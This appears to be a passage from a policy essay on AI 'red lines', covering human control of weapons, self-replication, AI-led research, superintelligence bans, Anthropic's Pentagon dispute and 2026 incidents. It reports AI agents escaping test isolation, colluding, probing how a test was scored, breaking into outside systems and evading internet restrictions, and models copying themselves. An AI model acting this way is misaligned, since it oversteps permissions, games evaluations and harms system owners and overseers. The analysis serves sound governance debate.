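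A government could also formally keep to the line while AI did most of the deciding. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five, and he correctly reported a false alarm. His presence mattered because he was prepared to doubt the computer. An officer with a few minutes to judge the output of an AI system that had always been right might not be prepared to doubt it, but the line would formally be kept because a human had made the decision.

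Negotiators in Geneva have not settled what counts as human control of an autonomous weapon. Armies have long used weapons that come close to lacking it, such as landmines, which explode without anyone choosing the moment or the victim. Most countries banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries that fear Russia started to leave. In 2021 United Nations investigators reported that drones able to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The investigators did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone while operating that way.

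Governments have become warier of endorsing limits as the wording has become more concrete. About 60 supported modest documents at the military AI summits of 2023 and 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 attending signed a non-binding pledge that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. The United States and China did not sign. A researcher who advised on the process said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, though tension between the United States and Europe also discouraged some. The Dutch defence minister called this a "prisoner's dilemma", because each government fears accepting tighter limits than its adversaries accept.

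A small change in the wording of a line on self-replication greatly changes what it forbids. Field and colleagues give the Beijing version as "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The scientists had written "should be able to", which forbids the ability as well as the act. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials when told to. The task was fairly easy, since the models had access to their own files and did not have to break into anything. If that counts as being able to copy oneself, developers crossed the Beijing line within a year of its publication. No case of unauthorised copying in the real world is well established, so a line that forbade only that would not clearly have been crossed.

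"Authorised" is also hard to apply. Programmers routinely let an AI agent start more copies of the same model to split up a long job. If a programmer tells an agent to use as many helpers as it needs, and the agent starts 500 on rented computers, it is unclear whether the programmer authorised them. An inspector who found the copies would have to read the instructions and decide what the programmer meant.

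### From under 1% to 26% in six months

Companies are gradually approaching the point where AI builds its successor without humans, although a ban on this sounds absolute. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its own model, Claude, "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures, but only a very large error could hide the increase.

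A rule against AI working "without humans" would allow a company to have AI do 26%, 60% or 95% of its work. A company at 100% could comply by hiring one person to approve the results each week. Governments that waited for the last human to leave would be acting very late, like governments that waited for Iran to enrich uranium to 90%.

Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the interview study described something like a gradual path, on which AI would first speed up people's work, then handle parts of it, then run complete research projects. None of these stages has an obvious boundary. One academic predicted that at the end "the human will become the bottleneck, the companies will try to remove the humans".

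Governments could instead set a numerical limit, for example that AI may lead no more than half of a company's research, but that share would be unusually open to interpretation. Two companies doing the same work could report 40% and 60% because they divided it into tasks differently, and each company would be doing its own measuring. Outsiders also may not see the most advanced systems. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could significantly speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use.

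### Banning a word that has changed its meaning

A ban on superintelligence has attracted the most public support of the five. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed within days. Some politicians also support a ban. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, who wants Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence" before 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are.

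Intelligence has no natural break at the point where a system becomes "super", so the draft treaty that bans superintelligence has to rely on training compute instead. The word has also become less useful because President Trump, who dislikes the term "AI", prefers "super intelligence", and his administration now uses it for the technology in general. Under that usage, a ban would cover an ordinary chatbot. Schelling noted that a negotiator can make an obvious outcome less obvious by multiplying definitions, and Trump has done this to superintelligence, intentionally or not.

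### What Washington and Beijing have named

The difference in vocabulary has already appeared in a diplomatic text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would start regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both official versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two passages otherwise match closely, and neither names anything that AI must not do.

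Trump and Xi came closer to a line in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said beforehand that the dialogue should help to keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His words, quoted in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, describe at least two different rules. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

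The first rule would cover a drone choosing one soldier to attack, while the second might not. VOA adds that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, so nobody can consult a text to settle the question. The tacit nuclear convention survived without a text, but every government knew which act to avoid. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

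Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen repeating that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on that sentence in 1985. It has outlasted most of the treaties from their time, perhaps because it is short and nobody has to do anything to comply with it. On AI, Trump said only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. The Lima commitment on nuclear launches is the best candidate so far for an AI line that future leaders will still recognise in forty years, because it is about as short as the 1985 sentence. Leaders would have to keep repeating it, and the Shenzhen declaration would have been an obvious place to bring Russia in.

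### Anthropic's two lines and the Pentagon

Endorsing a line is easy until somebody wants to cross it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is one of the few cases where a stated AI line has come under strong pressure. The company's terms barred the American military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that the company drop these restrictions. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose" and argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates.

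Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth used two laws to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation later that month, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". The military was still using Claude to support the bombing of Iran.

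Lin ruled in August that the designation under one of the two laws was unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the first law required a hostile motive, which Anthropic did not have. The majority held that the second law required only a reasonable belief that Claude posed a risk, such as refusing to work during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required a hostile motive.

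In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). At that point Anthropic had kept both restrictions and was still excluded.

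Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in the same month that it refused Hegseth. A pause might have put it behind its competitors, whereas it could keep the restrictions on military use just by refusing a contract change, and go on developing Claude. Anthropic says that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it could afford the loss. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock exchange on 19 November.

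Even these lines left some cases unclear. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the two sides had argued over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation already under way. Anthropic also defends its line on weapons partly by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. Unlike people who hold a taboo, a company that gives this reason might drop the line once the models improve.

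The case shows that a company can hold a line of its own, but the line gained little authority over anyone else. The appeals court's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Other companies may conclude that they should not state such lines at all. Yet less than two months later Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of Trump's trip. The administration seems to have objected at least as much to a contractor setting the limit as to the limit itself, though Bessent's version may well be looser.

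### Why quiet years count for less

The line against using nuclear weapons became stronger as years passed without a breach. An AI line could strengthen in the same way, but only if people can tell that nobody has crossed it. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose an observer has no idea how likely somebody is to cross a line in a given year. She treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, so her first estimate is 50%. If she is sure to hear of any crossing, her estimate after n years without a report is 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. If she would hear of only one crossing in ten, she learns much less from a year without a report.

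| Years without a known crossing | Estimated yearly chance of a crossing, if she hears of them all | The same, if she hears of one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 48% |
| 19 | 5% | 34% |
| 80 | 1% | 12% |

The record that President Johnson praised in 1964 was nineteen years long. If outsiders can barely see when a line is crossed, nineteen years without an observed crossing would reassure the observer about as much as one such year would if every crossing were visible. She has learned almost nothing from the two years since the Lima statement on nuclear launches.

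The calculation treats every year alike, so it leaves out how an unbroken record can discourage the next government from breaking it. But this effect also depends on violations being visible, because a leader who suspects that a rival has already crossed the line in secret won't believe there is an unbroken record to protect.

Inspections and company reports would both help. Schwab and colleagues cite one practitioner's view that international rules are most likely to emerge through practice, as voluntary commitments develop into shared assessments and market expectations. For this to work, companies would have to report honestly and keep using the same definitions for years.

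### The break-ins of 2026

A shocking event could establish a line faster. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument from Chatham House, a British research institute, that meaningful global coordination on AI will become possible only after a cross-border crisis. Liao thinks fatal mistakes with military AI will recur until one is bad enough to make everybody reconsider. He would rather governments worked out beforehand how an AI error could start a war.

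The nearest thing to such an event came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, which investigated afterwards, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had misconfigured. Schwab and colleagues add that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

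These incidents had consequences. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. The 22 leaders who called for global oversight cited AI systems that had recently gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four days after their statement, the United States and China agreed on their channel for reporting incidents.

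But a channel for reporting incidents implies that more will happen. No government declared in response that an AI agent must never break into an outside system, and nobody said what would happen if one did it again. The companies imposed the pauses on themselves. By the time of the September incident, OpenAI had already released Astra. If these events set a precedent, it may be that after a break-in the developer faces a few weeks' delay and some bad publicity. Schelling warned that people could weaken a line by breaking it early, when little is at stake. Nobody seems to have planned that here, but a series of harmless break-ins could have the same effect.

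It is too early to be sure. The bombing of Hiroshima did not immediately create a tradition of non-use either. The damage from the 2026 incidents was slight by comparison, and a worse incident later might lead people to see July as the first warning.

A rule that no AI agent may break into a system without its owner's permission would have a clear advantage over the five candidates in the table, because the victim can often detect a violation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Most countries' laws already forbid people to do this, so the rule would need little explanation.

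This line would still have two serious weaknesses. First, governments hack each other and are unlikely to give up using AI for it, so they would probably insist on an exception for break-ins that a human had ordered. Investigators would then have to find out what the human had ordered, which is harder than finding the break-in. Second, honest parties cross this line by accident, which rarely happens with a ban on nuclear explosions. In 2026 two leading AI companies and a government institute reported unauthorised actions by agents they were testing, partly to find out how dangerous the models were. A rival who saw another such break-in could not tell from the act alone whether it was an attack or a badly run safety test.
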